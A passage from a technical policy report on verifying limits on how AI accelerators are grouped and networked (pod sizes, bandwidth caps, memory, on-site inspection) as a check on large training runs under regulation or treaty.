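# Verifying limits on how AI accelerators are grouped and connected

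## What the limits are and what a verifier has to confirm

Interconnect limits are proposed rules for AI data centres that cap how many AI chips an operator may join with fast links, and how fast data may pass between each such group and everything outside it. They are meant to let the chips run existing AI models for customers while making it so slow to train a large new model across many groups that few would attempt it.

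Much of the interest in these rules comes from people who work on international agreements about AI, and confidentiality is a large part of the appeal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that an inspector can check cables and switches without seeing the algorithms, data and model weights that a developer guards most closely. Verification still involves much more than looking at cables, and the operator may have good reasons to cheat.

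### The wiring of an AI data centre

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. A node is a server that holds several accelerators, often eight. Nodes sit in tall metal cabinets called racks, and a large machine hall can hold tens of thousands of accelerators.

Three networks carry data in and around such a hall, at very different speeds. The fastest connects accelerators within a node or, in newer designs, across a whole rack, as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 of them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts these links at about 600,000 megabytes per second (MB/s) in a well-equipped server with A100 chips, which are several generations old. The second network connects nodes and racks to one another, at speeds that Scher and Thiergart say often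 exceed 400 gigabits per second, or 50,000 MB/s. The third connects the building to the internet and the operator's other sites, and carries users' requests in and answers out. Halls commonly also have a slower management network, which technicians use to restart and monitor machines. AI work does not use this network, but it could still carry data, so a verifier cannot ignore it.

In this report, a pod is a group of accelerators with fast links inside it and restricted links to everything outside. It might be a single node, a rack, or several racks. (In the industry, the word often means any block of machines that a supplier sells or installs together, with no restriction implied.) The pod boundary is the set of all links through which data can enter or leave the pod. An interconnect limit restricts traffic across this boundary, whether it goes to the next rack or to another continent, and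 leaves the fast links inside each pod unrestricted.

### Why training needs the links and inference does not

An AI model is a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The chips run the model on a piece of text, compare its output with the text that followed, and calculate a small correction to each weight, called the gradient, that would have improved the output. One copy of the model would take far too long to process the training data, so developers run many copies in parallel and give each a different share of it.

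Each copy processes different text, so after each step the copies hold different corrections. If each copy applied only its own, the copies would drift apart, and the developer would end up with many badly trained models instead of one good one. To prevent this, the copies share their corrections and all apply the average before the next step, a process called gradient synchronisation. Each copy has one correction for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model itself. In conventional training, this exchange happens every few seconds for weeks or months.

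Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. The model's weights stay fixed, so copies serving different customers need nothing from each other. Only the requests and replies cross the pod boundary, and for a chatbot these amount to a few kilobytes each time. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran both kinds of work on two linked nodes, traffic between the nodes averaged about 1,000 MB/s for training and about 0.01 MB/s for inference. The ratio is roughly 100,000 to 1, though the test used only four accelerators running small models.

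Although inference needs so little communication, the rule allows pods instead of isolating every chip because large models do not fit on one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, while eight of Nvidia's H100 accelerators together hold 640 gigabytes. Even to answer a single question, the operator has to spread the model over more than one eight-chip server, and the chips constantly pass intermediate results to each other. Serving the model therefore requires fast links within a group, but generally not between groups.

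All of this describes current training methods. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, narrows the gap. Both pairs of researchers consider further progress in it the main threat to the approach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, consists largely of inference and may not fit the pattern either.

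### From a fixed set of chips to a cap on cables

The idea goes back to 2024, when Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described a "Fixed Set", a small number of chips that connect tightly to one another and cannot easily connect to any others. The chips are sold with this restriction in place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser variant, which has no predefined group but an adjustable cap on how many chips may interconnect, or on the total bandwidth between them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal addressed to the US office that licenses chip exports, suggests selling chips abroad in fixed sets with bandwidth bottlenecks, so that buyers could not use them for unauthorised training. It notes that some of the mechanisms it lists would need years of research before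 anyone could rely on them.

Scher and Thiergart, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, proposed putting the restriction in the network instead of the chip. Their version works on accelerators that operators already own. Special networking equipment would have a physical switch with one position for ordinary fast links and another for a very slow link, and an inspector or a camera could see which position it was in. Their worked example uses pods of 128 accelerators and a cap of 0.125 MB/s in each direction. They claim only that this might make large training something like a hundred times slower, not that it would make it impossible. The design allows occasional use of the fast position because loading a large model into a pod through the slow link would take weeks.

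Limiting existing chips requires physical access. A fixed set built at the factory could in principle work without monitoring, whereas a cap in the cabling requires inspections, cameras and some control over where the networking equipment comes from. The cap is also easy to undo. Scher and Thiergart count this partly as a merit, because a government could lift the limit if large training became safe, and partly as a weakness, because a government could also change its mind and re-cable. They argue that chip-level mechanisms would not survive years of open defiance either. That seems right, but building unregulated chips takes a country years, and replacing switches presumably does not.

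### The draft treaty

A year later MIRI published a proposed agreement that could include such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop progress towards AI able to outperform humans at every cognitive task, but existing models would remain in use.

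The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the multiplications and additions in a training run. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance, hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft bans all training above 10^24, and for models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10^23. These limits are strict. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the limit for any model.

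Operations are hard to count from outside, so the draft also regulates hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster" and must be housed in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip limit follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s working in a low-precision format at half their peak rate perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a group that stays below the registration threshold can do a little unmonitored training but would need a long time to do a forbidden amount.

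Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnects and, where available, serial numbers. Broken and surplus chips would stay on it until someone certified their destruction. An operator could not avoid registration by dividing a hall into small pods, because the definition covers chips that are merely in the same place. It also covers chips in different places if the links between servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (3,125 MB/s). That threshold is thousands of times higher than the caps under discussion for pods, but it only determines which chips come under supervision and does not restrict how the operator may wire them.

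Article VII, on chip-use verification, covers the connections between chips. Parties accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. The listed methods are inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips themselves, and rerunning declared work to check the declared result. The coalition's technical body may restrict how chips operate, and the first restriction listed is on "bandwidth and latency between different chips", so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must confirm that it stays off.

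The draft therefore permits an interconnect limit but does not require one, and it sets neither a pod size nor a cap. A limit alone would not enforce the draft's thresholds. By the arithmetic above, a single pod of 128 H100s, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three months without sending any gradients outside the pod.

### Five claims inside one

An operator might declare that a hall's 1,024 accelerators are in eight isolated pods of 128, with a cap on each pod's traffic. A verifier would have to confirm five separate things before accepting that statement.

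1. The count: the declaration covers every accelerator on the site, including spares and machines that are switched off.
2. The pod size: no pod holds more accelerators than the rule allows. Here that means no more than 128 with fast links among them.
3. The closed boundary: no undeclared link crosses a pod boundary, whether by cable, by radio or through the management network.
4. The capped traffic: the data passing over the declared links stays under the agreed rate, apart from agreed exceptions such as the loading of a model.
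5. Continuity: the first four remain true between one check and the next.

The claims depend on one another. If the count is wrong, the hall may contain a ninth pod that no one is watching. If the boundary is open, a traffic meter on the declared link can show an accurate, harmless-looking figure while the gradients travel by another route. An inspector's visit is evidence about the months around it only if continuity holds, and continuity deserves special scrutiny when the scheme's central component is a switch that has a fast setting.

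The limits also call for different kinds of evidence. A person walking through the hall can count accelerators and follow visible cables but cannot see how much data is flowing. A program that reports traffic can measure that flow but cannot count the accelerators or trace the cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose prototype is such a program, say an operator's report has to establish that the monitor accounts for every link between nodes and that nobody has altered the figures. Their own monitor covered only the main network port of each server and the internal connection between its chips. They say a complete one would also cover every other physical port and the management networks. In the terms used here, they tested capped traffic but assumed a closed boundary, which is reasonable for a first prototype but would not be for an inspection. Scher and Thiergart, who worry about the boundary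 more than most, suggest putting each pod inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a wireless link at the speed of a good mobile phone could be enough for some methods of distributed training.

Even together, the five claims cover only declared sites, the facilities that an operator has reported and opened to verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider problem. A verifier must check that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The five claims help only with known data centres, so finding hidden ones falls to chip tracking, intelligence services and whistleblowers.

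### How much proof, and for whom

How strong a verifier's evidence must be depends on who might be lying and what help they could get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies' general safety and security practices. The levels don't address network cabling, but they show how much the requirements can vary. The lowest level is an audit lasting a few weeks that relies on ordinary access to the models and some internal information. The highest, which the proposal calls "treaty-grade", is continuous verification designed to catch active deception.

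In a cooperative audit, the operator wants to show compliance, perhaps to reassure customers or a government, and can withdraw at any time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin designed their protocol for roughly this situation, as a confidence-building measure within one country. The operator installs the verifier's monitoring program and, in the weakest version, only promises that the figures are right. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this arrangement "trivially spoofable" because the program runs on the operator's own machines, and they think an average developer could defeat it. The audit may still be worth having, because it can help an honest company find its own mistakes and forces a dishonest one to falsify records deliberately, so some people would know about the falsification.

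An operator may well want to cheat a domestic regulator, but it is subject to that regulator's laws. Scher and colleagues note that a state can require owners to report their chips, review sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and send in the police. They also mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. These powers allow each technical measure to be weaker, because a suspicious reading leads to a search, which can lead to a penalty. The regulator still needs records that will hold up when the operator contests them, and files the operator could have edited are weak evidence.

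A treaty between rivals removes most of those supports. The operator may be backed by a government with engineers, money and control over the local police. Scher and Thiergart assume this and ask readers to picture the United States and China each checking the other. Baker and colleagues require methods that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". No single device meets that standard today. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to interviews and national intelligence, and judge that an adversary could probably get around the technical ones until much more research has been done. Scher and colleagues reach a similar view and would begin with inspectors permanently on the site. The verifier has one advantage that an auditor lacks. As Baker and colleagues note, a treaty can define refusal to cooperate as a violation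 in itself.

The same evidence is therefore worth more in some settings than in others. A month of traffic logs showing every pod under its cap might be enough for a cooperative audit, and a regulator could use them as a reason not to inspect this quarter. They would prove almost nothing to a rival state that had no other evidence.

### The present legal position

No law or international agreement in force appears to impose an interconnect limit on AI data centres. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their own draft does not exist. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin still described the limit as something companies could adopt voluntarily and regulation could require later.

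Some related rules are easily confused with these limits. According to rebuilding.tech, American export controls on AI chips apply to chips above specific performance parameters. They govern which chips a buyer abroad may receive, but not how the buyer connects them in a data centre. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would also require "chip security mechanisms" in advanced accelerators before export. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives export certificates and periodic location checks as examples, but a chip's location does not reveal how many other chips it is connected to.

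The closest thing to a pod limit in actual use seems to be a voluntary security measure. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, limits outgoing bandwidth as one of its protections against theft, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. The weights of a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes, so a thief would need a long time to get them out through a low-bandwidth link. A pod limit relies on the same physical principle, but Anthropic sets its limit to protect itself and can still connect its own accelerators to one another as tightly as it likes.

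## How pod size and bandwidth caps are set

To be usable, a limit on bandwidth between pods must give a number and specify where and over what period to measure it, because the same data hall can pass or fail depending on those two choices. An inspector could not check a rule that only required "slow links".

A 2023 executive order required the US Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters, and in September 2024 the department proposed a definition of those clusters. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary, quotes the definition: machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", with computing capacity above 10^20 operations per second. The order had used 100 Gbit/s, as Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, pointed out. The quoted phrase doesn't specify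 whether the 300 Gbit/s threshold applies to one cable, all the cables of one server, or the links between switches.

JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has four accelerators in each node and four network adapters of 200 Gbit/s, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), and the links between its switches run at 400 Gbit/s. The machine would fall below the American threshold if bandwidth were measured per adapter, but above it if a node's adapters were added together, for a total of 800 Gbit/s. The American rule would only have required a report, but in an interconnect limit the same ambiguity could decide whether an operator had broken a treaty.

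Scher and colleagues avoid it in their draft treaty by adding up the bandwidth between separate servers. Lucid Computing, which is building a prototype, gives the fullest specification of an actual cap in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The cap is 1 gigabit per second in each direction at the external link of each 72-accelerator pod, averaged over 60 seconds.

### The gap between inference and training

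A bandwidth cap has to be high enough for permitted inference but too low for prohibited training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much traffic each needs for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights.

In training, a full set of gradients is 671 billion × 2 bytes, or about 1.34 terabytes (TB), and each pod sends and receives that much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the link has to carry about 134,000 MB/s in each direction, though real step times vary widely.

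For inference, the traffic consists of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow two bytes per token and 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator, which is about the most that current hardware manages with this model. A pod of 72 accelerators handles 720,000 tokens per second, or about 1.4 MB/s. Training needs roughly 90,000 times as much bandwidth.

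A bandwidth cap slows conventional training because accelerators must exchange data before each new step. In a run with 10 seconds of computation per step and a 1.34 TB exchange between steps, the accelerators would wait 27 seconds for the exchange to finish over an ordinary data-centre link of 50,000 MB/s. They would wait about 3 hours at 125 MB/s and about 15 days at 1 MB/s. A training run has many thousands of steps.

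A developer facing a cap would not train conventionally, though. Scher and Thiergart allow for this in their calculation, which uses Llama 3.1 405B. They start with 131,000 MB/s for training, close to the DeepSeek figure. For inference, they take Meta's published speed for reading prompts, 5,000 tokens per second on 16 accelerators, and scale it to a pod of 128. At 17 bits per token, enough to identify any entry in the model's vocabulary, that comes to 0.085 MB/s. They use the reading speed because it is the more demanding case, with writing answers about five times slower. At this point in the calculation, training uses about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

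They then cut the training estimate by a factor of 10,000, because published experiments suggested that groups of chips could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each update about a hundredfold. The adjusted run sends 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They admit that multiplying the two reductions is crude, particularly as the compression result came from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The adjustment shrinks the gap between the inference and training estimates, where a cap can be placed, from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150. Their cap of 0.125 MB/s is about 1.5 times the inference estimate and one-hundredth of the adjusted training estimate.

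A training run can also be divided by pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results, called activations, to the pod that holds the next ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for one token are 16,384 two-byte numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, compared with two bytes for the same token as text. The gap is therefore a factor of about 15,000 in each direction, much less than for uncompressed gradients. Scher and Thiergart also note that activations are only modestly larger in a much larger model, whereas gradients grow in proportion to the number of weights.

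### Three proposals in one unit

Network engineers usually quote bandwidth in bits (eight to a byte), which makes the proposed caps look more alike than they are. The caps compare as follows in megabytes per second.

| Proposal | Where the cap applies | Cap (MB/s) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Boundary of a 128-accelerator pod, each direction | 0.125 | None given |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, default range | Between nodes | 0.125 to 1.25 | None given |
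| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, suggested hard limit | Between two test nodes of two accelerators each | 1 | Continuous |
| Lucid Computing | Boundary of a 72-accelerator pod, each direction | 125 | 60-second average |

Lucid's cap is 100 times the top of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's range and 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's figure. Most of the difference comes from what each proposal counts as normal inference.

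Lucid assumes newer accelerators, which let its pod read up to 450,000 tokens per second, about 11 times Scher and Thiergart's estimate for a pod with more chips. It allows 4 bytes per token instead of about 2, then triples the result to cover encryption, message formatting and repeated transmissions. Together, these two steps raise the estimate by a factor of nearly 6, bringing text traffic to 5 or 6 MB/s. Allowing for users who send many pictures raises it to 60 MB/s, roughly another factor of 11. Lucid also leaves twice the worst case as headroom, while Scher and Thiergart leave one and a half times their estimate. Multiplied together, these differences account for the whole factor of 1,000.

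None of them is unreasonable, and Lucid's are closer to how a commercial service works. But its numbers deserve some caution. Lucid states that an AI research tool generated the appendix containing them, and that nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their limit differently, by running jobs on four accelerators and looking for a threshold that separated the jobs. They say the thresholds are specific to that setup, and their own calculations support this. The 72-accelerator pod in their DeepSeek example needs 1.4 MB/s for text alone, which exceeds both the 1 MB/s hard limit and the top of the default range. Applying the same limit to full racks would therefore penalise ordinary chatbots.

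The proposals also differ in the training they are meant to stop. Scher and Thiergart worry about a run that needs 13.1 MB/s per pod. Lucid's pod computes perhaps five or six times as fast as 128 H100s, so the same kind of run might use about 70 MB/s there, and Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s would allow it. Lucid can accept such a loose cap because it also relies on limiting the memory in each pod.

### Memory and the size of a pod

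Training a model takes far more memory than serving it. To serve a model, a pod needs memory for the weights and the conversations in progress. To train it, the pod must also store the gradients and the running statistics that the training procedure keeps for every weight.

Lucid's pod is one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack, with 13.5 TB of fast memory across its 72 accelerators. Lucid estimates that a current frontier model has 6 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that model occupies 6 TB and leaves about 7 TB free. Suppose the operator secretly wants to train a model ten times that size. Training takes about 8 bytes per weight with the most memory-efficient published methods and about 16 with ordinary ones, so 60 trillion weights need 480 to 960 TB. A single copy of the model would therefore need the memory of 36 to 71 pods.

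This undermines an assumption of most low-communication training methods, which is that every group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and can work alone for hundreds of steps. If one copy is spread over 36 pods, no pod can work alone, because every token's activations have to cross pod boundaries as they pass through the model. At 33 kilobytes per token, a 125 MB/s link carries fewer than 4,000 tokens per second. Lucid estimates that 36 unrestricted pods would together process over 400,000 tokens per second.

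The argument holds only if the verifier knows how much memory is present, and counting accelerators is not enough to establish that. The same rack also has slower memory attached to its ordinary processors, which brings the total to 30.5 TB and reduces the number of pods needed per copy from 36 to 16. Undeclared disks would reduce it further, although moving data to and from disk slows the work. Lucid therefore proposes that operators declare the storage in each pod, that the amount be capped, and that inspectors check it.

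The protection has a larger gap for smaller models. By the same figures, 13.5 TB can hold everything needed to train a model of 0.8 to 1.7 trillion weights, ignoring working space. DeepSeek-R1 would need between 5 and 11 TB, so it fits. Copies of it in different pods could train separately and exchange only occasional updates. Lucid says it makes no claim about models that fit in one pod, but maintains that the cap, together with a router that assigns requests to pods at random, would stop such training runs from spreading efficiently over many pods. If updates can shrink as far as Scher and Thiergart estimate, the cap would contribute little to stopping that spread.

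Scher and Thiergart chose a pod size of 128 because Meta used groups of 128 H100s, each working on one copy of Llama 3.1 405B, for most of that model's training. A pod of this size has enough memory to hold a training copy, so only the bandwidth cap can limit the model's training. This is a further reason for the cap to be so tight.

With a smaller pod, memory would again be a constraint. Llama 3.1 405B fits on 11 H100s for inference, while Lucid's lower figure of 8 bytes per weight implies 41 for training. A pod between those sizes could serve the model but not hold a training copy. Legitimate users would be worse off, because Scher and Thiergart expect significant efficiency gains from larger inference pods, up to perhaps 128 chips. They also point out that with very small pods, such as four chips, even inference would be slow for the largest models. A regulator might want to slow inference,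 but that is a different policy from restricting training.

### Getting a model into its pod

A bandwidth cap low enough to keep gradients from leaving a pod also slows the loading of a model into it. Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load over Scher and Thiergart's 0.125 MB/s link. It would take nine days at 1 MB/s and less than two hours at 125 MB/s.

Lucid's higher cap might therefore need no exception. Its 6 TB model would load in about 13 hours, and an operator that changed models every few months could tolerate that. Restarts would be a bigger problem, because the reference pod's 4 TB of fast storage can't hold a spare copy of the model. The pod would apparently have to fetch the weights again after every power cut.

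With the tighter caps, an exception is unavoidable. Scher and Thiergart propose using the physical switch to allow a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. At 50,000 MB/s, the connection could transfer all of Llama 3.1 405B in 16 seconds. In a minute it could carry 3 TB, enough for more than two complete gradient exchanges for DeepSeek-R1. One connection every two days is still very little for training. At 10 seconds per step, the pods would run for over 17,000 steps between exchanges, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite tried no more than 500. But because so much data can move in a short time, a rule should fix the length of the window and the volume of data as well as the frequency.

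Treating incoming and outgoing traffic differently also helps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin observe that loading a model moves a large amount of data into the pod and almost nothing out. Training, by contrast, needs traffic both ways. A switch that lifted the cap only on incoming traffic would let the weights in while still limiting the gradients the pod could send out. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for the two directions in normal operation as well, since a pod generates text much more slowly than it processes prompts. By their figures, answers need about 0.017 MB/s, a fifth of the allowance for prompts.

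Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention three ways to handle loading. The verifier could judge traffic by its total over a longer period, make an exception for infrequent bursts, or require every model to pass through a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model is permitted before sending it on.

Judging by long-period totals is the weakest of these, because an allowance that permits an 810-gigabyte load also permits a gradient exchange of the same size. The trusted server gives the best evidence, since the verifier learns what crossed the boundary and not just how much, but the operator must put its most valuable file on a machine that a rival helped design. For a treaty between hostile states, an inward-only window with a fixed volume looks like the more realistic compromise, provided the switch works as described.

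### Pictures, agents and models that span several racks

Text fits under a bandwidth cap more easily than pictures do. A one-megabyte picture takes 8 seconds to leave a pod at 0.125 MB/s, and all 128 accelerators share that link. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to handle this, but they suggest keeping most pods to text and supervising a few others more closely, or letting models accept pictures and sound but produce only text. Compressing the data on each side of the link is another option, but they think it could be difficult.

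Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments suggest that the problem is smaller than Scher and Thiergart feared, at least for video, which takes so long to compute that little of it is waiting to be sent at any time. Image generation peaked at about 0.7 MB/s, below their 1 MB/s limit, but the test served only one request every two seconds on a tiny cluster. A full rack serving images to the public would presumably go well over the limit. They advise fitting each limit to the kind of work a pod does, which is sensible but requires the verifier to know what that work is.

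AI agents create another kind of traffic because they pull in data from many places when they search the web or run programs. Lucid would move these tasks outside the pod. The model writes a search request, a machine outside the pod carries it out, and the result comes back as a new prompt. Everything that crosses the pod boundary is then a prompt or an answer, and the pod's computing speed limits how much of either it can handle. Lucid calls this change the most burdensome part of its design for developers, since they would have to rebuild software that now runs next to the model.

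Some models are too large for one node or rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that real inference clusters often use dozens of accelerators spread over many nodes, while the models in their own tests fitted on one or two chips. When a model spans several machines, the machines exchange activations instead of text. Suppose Lucid's pod were split in half and had to pass 450,000 tokens per second between the halves, at 33 kilobytes per token. This legitimate work would require nearly 15,000 MB/s, over 100 times Lucid's cap.

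A limit that applies between nodes would forbid this. The limit must apply at the edge of the whole group of machines that serves one copy of the model, even if the group fills several racks, and the rule must cap the group's size. Pods grow with the largest permitted model, and each enlargement weakens the memory restriction, because a pod big enough to serve that model can also train a fairly large one.

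### Peaks, averages and totals

Traffic is uneven because prompts arrive in bunches and gradients move in short bursts between periods of calculation. A cap of 125 MB/s can apply to a link's peak speed or only to its average speed, and a cap on the average allows bursts above 125 MB/s.

A bandwidth cap is stricter when it is averaged over a shorter period. With Lucid's 60-second average, a pod may move 7.5 gigabytes in any minute, all at once if the link is fast enough. Lucid mentions an hour as another possible interval, which at the same nominal rate would allow a single burst of 450 gigabytes, more than half of a full gradient exchange for Llama 3.1 405B. The daily total is the same, but a pod that can send its updates in one burst spends less time waiting for them.

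A fixed maximum speed is the strictest version, and the verifier doesn't have to catch brief peaks. It also causes more delays for users. Scher and Thiergart's cap is only one and a half times their estimate of average demand, so if twice the usual number of prompts arrived together, some would have to queue.

Unlike a device that limits traffic, an alarm depends on readings taken at intervals. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor takes one every 15 seconds and can miss what happens in between. They consider alarms on momentary speed unreliable in any case and prefer to count volume, with an alert when a node sends more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A running total includes every burst, even those between readings.

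The two thresholds do not match, however. Two gigabytes an hour is an average of 0.56 MB/s, so a node running steadily at 0.6 MB/s would set off the volume alarm without reaching the 1 MB/s limit. This made no difference for the small test cluster, where text inference averaged about 0.01 MB/s. But the 72-accelerator pod from the DeepSeek example would send and receive about 5 gigabytes in an hour of ordinary work, so it would set off the 2-gigabyte alarm every hour.

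In 30 days, a pod capped at 0.125 MB/s can send 324 GB, less than half of one uncompressed gradient exchange for Llama 3.1 405B. With a cap of 125 MB/s, it can send 324 TB, enough for 400 such exchanges.

### Who sets the number, and for how long

There is no agreed method for calculating a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose theirs partly by eye, from graphs of their test runs, and list a better procedure as future work. Scher and Thiergart call their limits illustrative and say that setting real ones would require extensive discussion with AI developers, who know how much traffic their services produce.

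Developers also have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol, the verifier proposes a default cap, and an operator that can demonstrate unusually high needs may negotiate a looser one. Any increase that gives honest operators more headroom also gives dishonest ones more capacity for training. Lucid estimates that the slowdown its design imposes on a prohibited run is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap ten times higher would make the design one-tenth as effective. Lucid therefore recommends basing the cap on a model of the actual workload rather than on the capacity data centres usually install.

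Any cap will go out of date. Faster accelerators handle more tokens and need a higher cap for the same service, while better low-communication methods let training succeed under a lower one. Scher and Thiergart see some room to lower the cap because text compresses well, perhaps to less than one bit per token, where their calculation allowed 17. The Commerce Department expected its far simpler reporting thresholds to go out of date too, and said in the Federal Register (2024) that it would update the technical conditions as the technology advanced. A government can do that by issuing a new rule, but treaty partners would have to agree on each revision, and one of them might be content with a cap that no longer works.

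## On-site inspection of hardware and cabling

On-site inspectors enter a data centre and compare it with the operator's description. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these visits as usable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Nobody seems to have published a full procedure for inspecting an interconnect limit. The closest proposals cover chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how American officials or accredited auditors could check that exported accelerators are still where the buyer said they would be. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how to inspect individual chips for evidence of forbidden training. A footnote suggests exempting some chips if their wiring keeps them out of large training runs, but the paper leaves confirming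 that wiring out of scope. Scher and Thiergart think visits and cameras could confirm it fairly easily, and expect secret communication devices to be a bigger problem. An inspectorate could therefore borrow procedures for paperwork and counting chips from existing proposals, but would have to develop its own for inspecting cables.

### The declaration and the building

The operator first hands over documents. Avellar and Grunewald ask for an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. For a pod limit, the operator would add a network map that shows every switch, every port, both ends of every cable, and where each pod ends. These documents commit the operator to one account before the inspectors choose where to look, but they are not yet evidence for any of the five claims.

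Some mismatches will be innocent, because technicians routinely replace accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. On a site with 1,000 pods of 128 accelerators, the same rate would mean about 576 replacements a year. An inventory one month old would have nearly 50 wrong entries, so the operator has to log replacements as they happen.

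The inspectors then check the building against its design. For scale, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt AI site with five buildings, four data halls in each, and storage and ordinary servers alongside the accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s. At that rate, the site could run around 150,000 H100s, or more than 1,100 pods of 128.

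Inspectors walk through the halls with the floor plan and look for rooms, ducts and shafts that are missing from it. They can also compare the power supply with the inventory. Each hall on the 150-megawatt site receives about 7.5 megawatts, enough for roughly 7,500 H100s. If a hall's inventory listed only 4,000, inspectors would ask the operator to explain the difference, which could be innocent because operators build ahead of demand. This step supports the count by showing where undeclared machines could be, and the closed boundary by showing where undeclared cables could run.

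The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, does something similar called "design information verification". A state submits the design of a facility, inspectors compare the building with it, and they return during the facility's life to look for changes. The first visit is best made during construction, because inspectors who arrive after the halls are full cannot check much of what lies under the floor.

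### Counting accelerators

Inspectors check the inventory by choosing entries at random, going to the rack listed for each one and comparing serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart propose this for tracking chips, and it works well for detecting accelerators that have left the site. It cannot reveal an accelerator that was never in the inventory, which is the worse problem for an interconnect limit. Inspectors therefore also have to choose racks, storerooms and loading bays at random and check that every accelerator there appears in the inventory. Warehouse auditors check records against stock and stock against records for the same reason.

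Serial numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because labels can be removed. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI servers to China. The group allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's compliance teams to inspect, and workers allegedly used hair dryers to remove the labels from the real machines (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions*). According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment also describes a defendant who posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but a consultant to it has pleaded guilty (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*).

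Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the credentials of everyone they meet against the names submitted in advance, examine labels for tampering, and make sure the equipment works. They would use serial numbers as a first screen and confirm them with attestation, in which a powered-on chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity. A replica could not produce this statement because it has no genuine chip inside.

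A country could commit the equivalent fraud under a treaty by leaving convincing dummies in the declared pods and using the real accelerators to train a model elsewhere. The pods would then pass every other check.

### Following the cables

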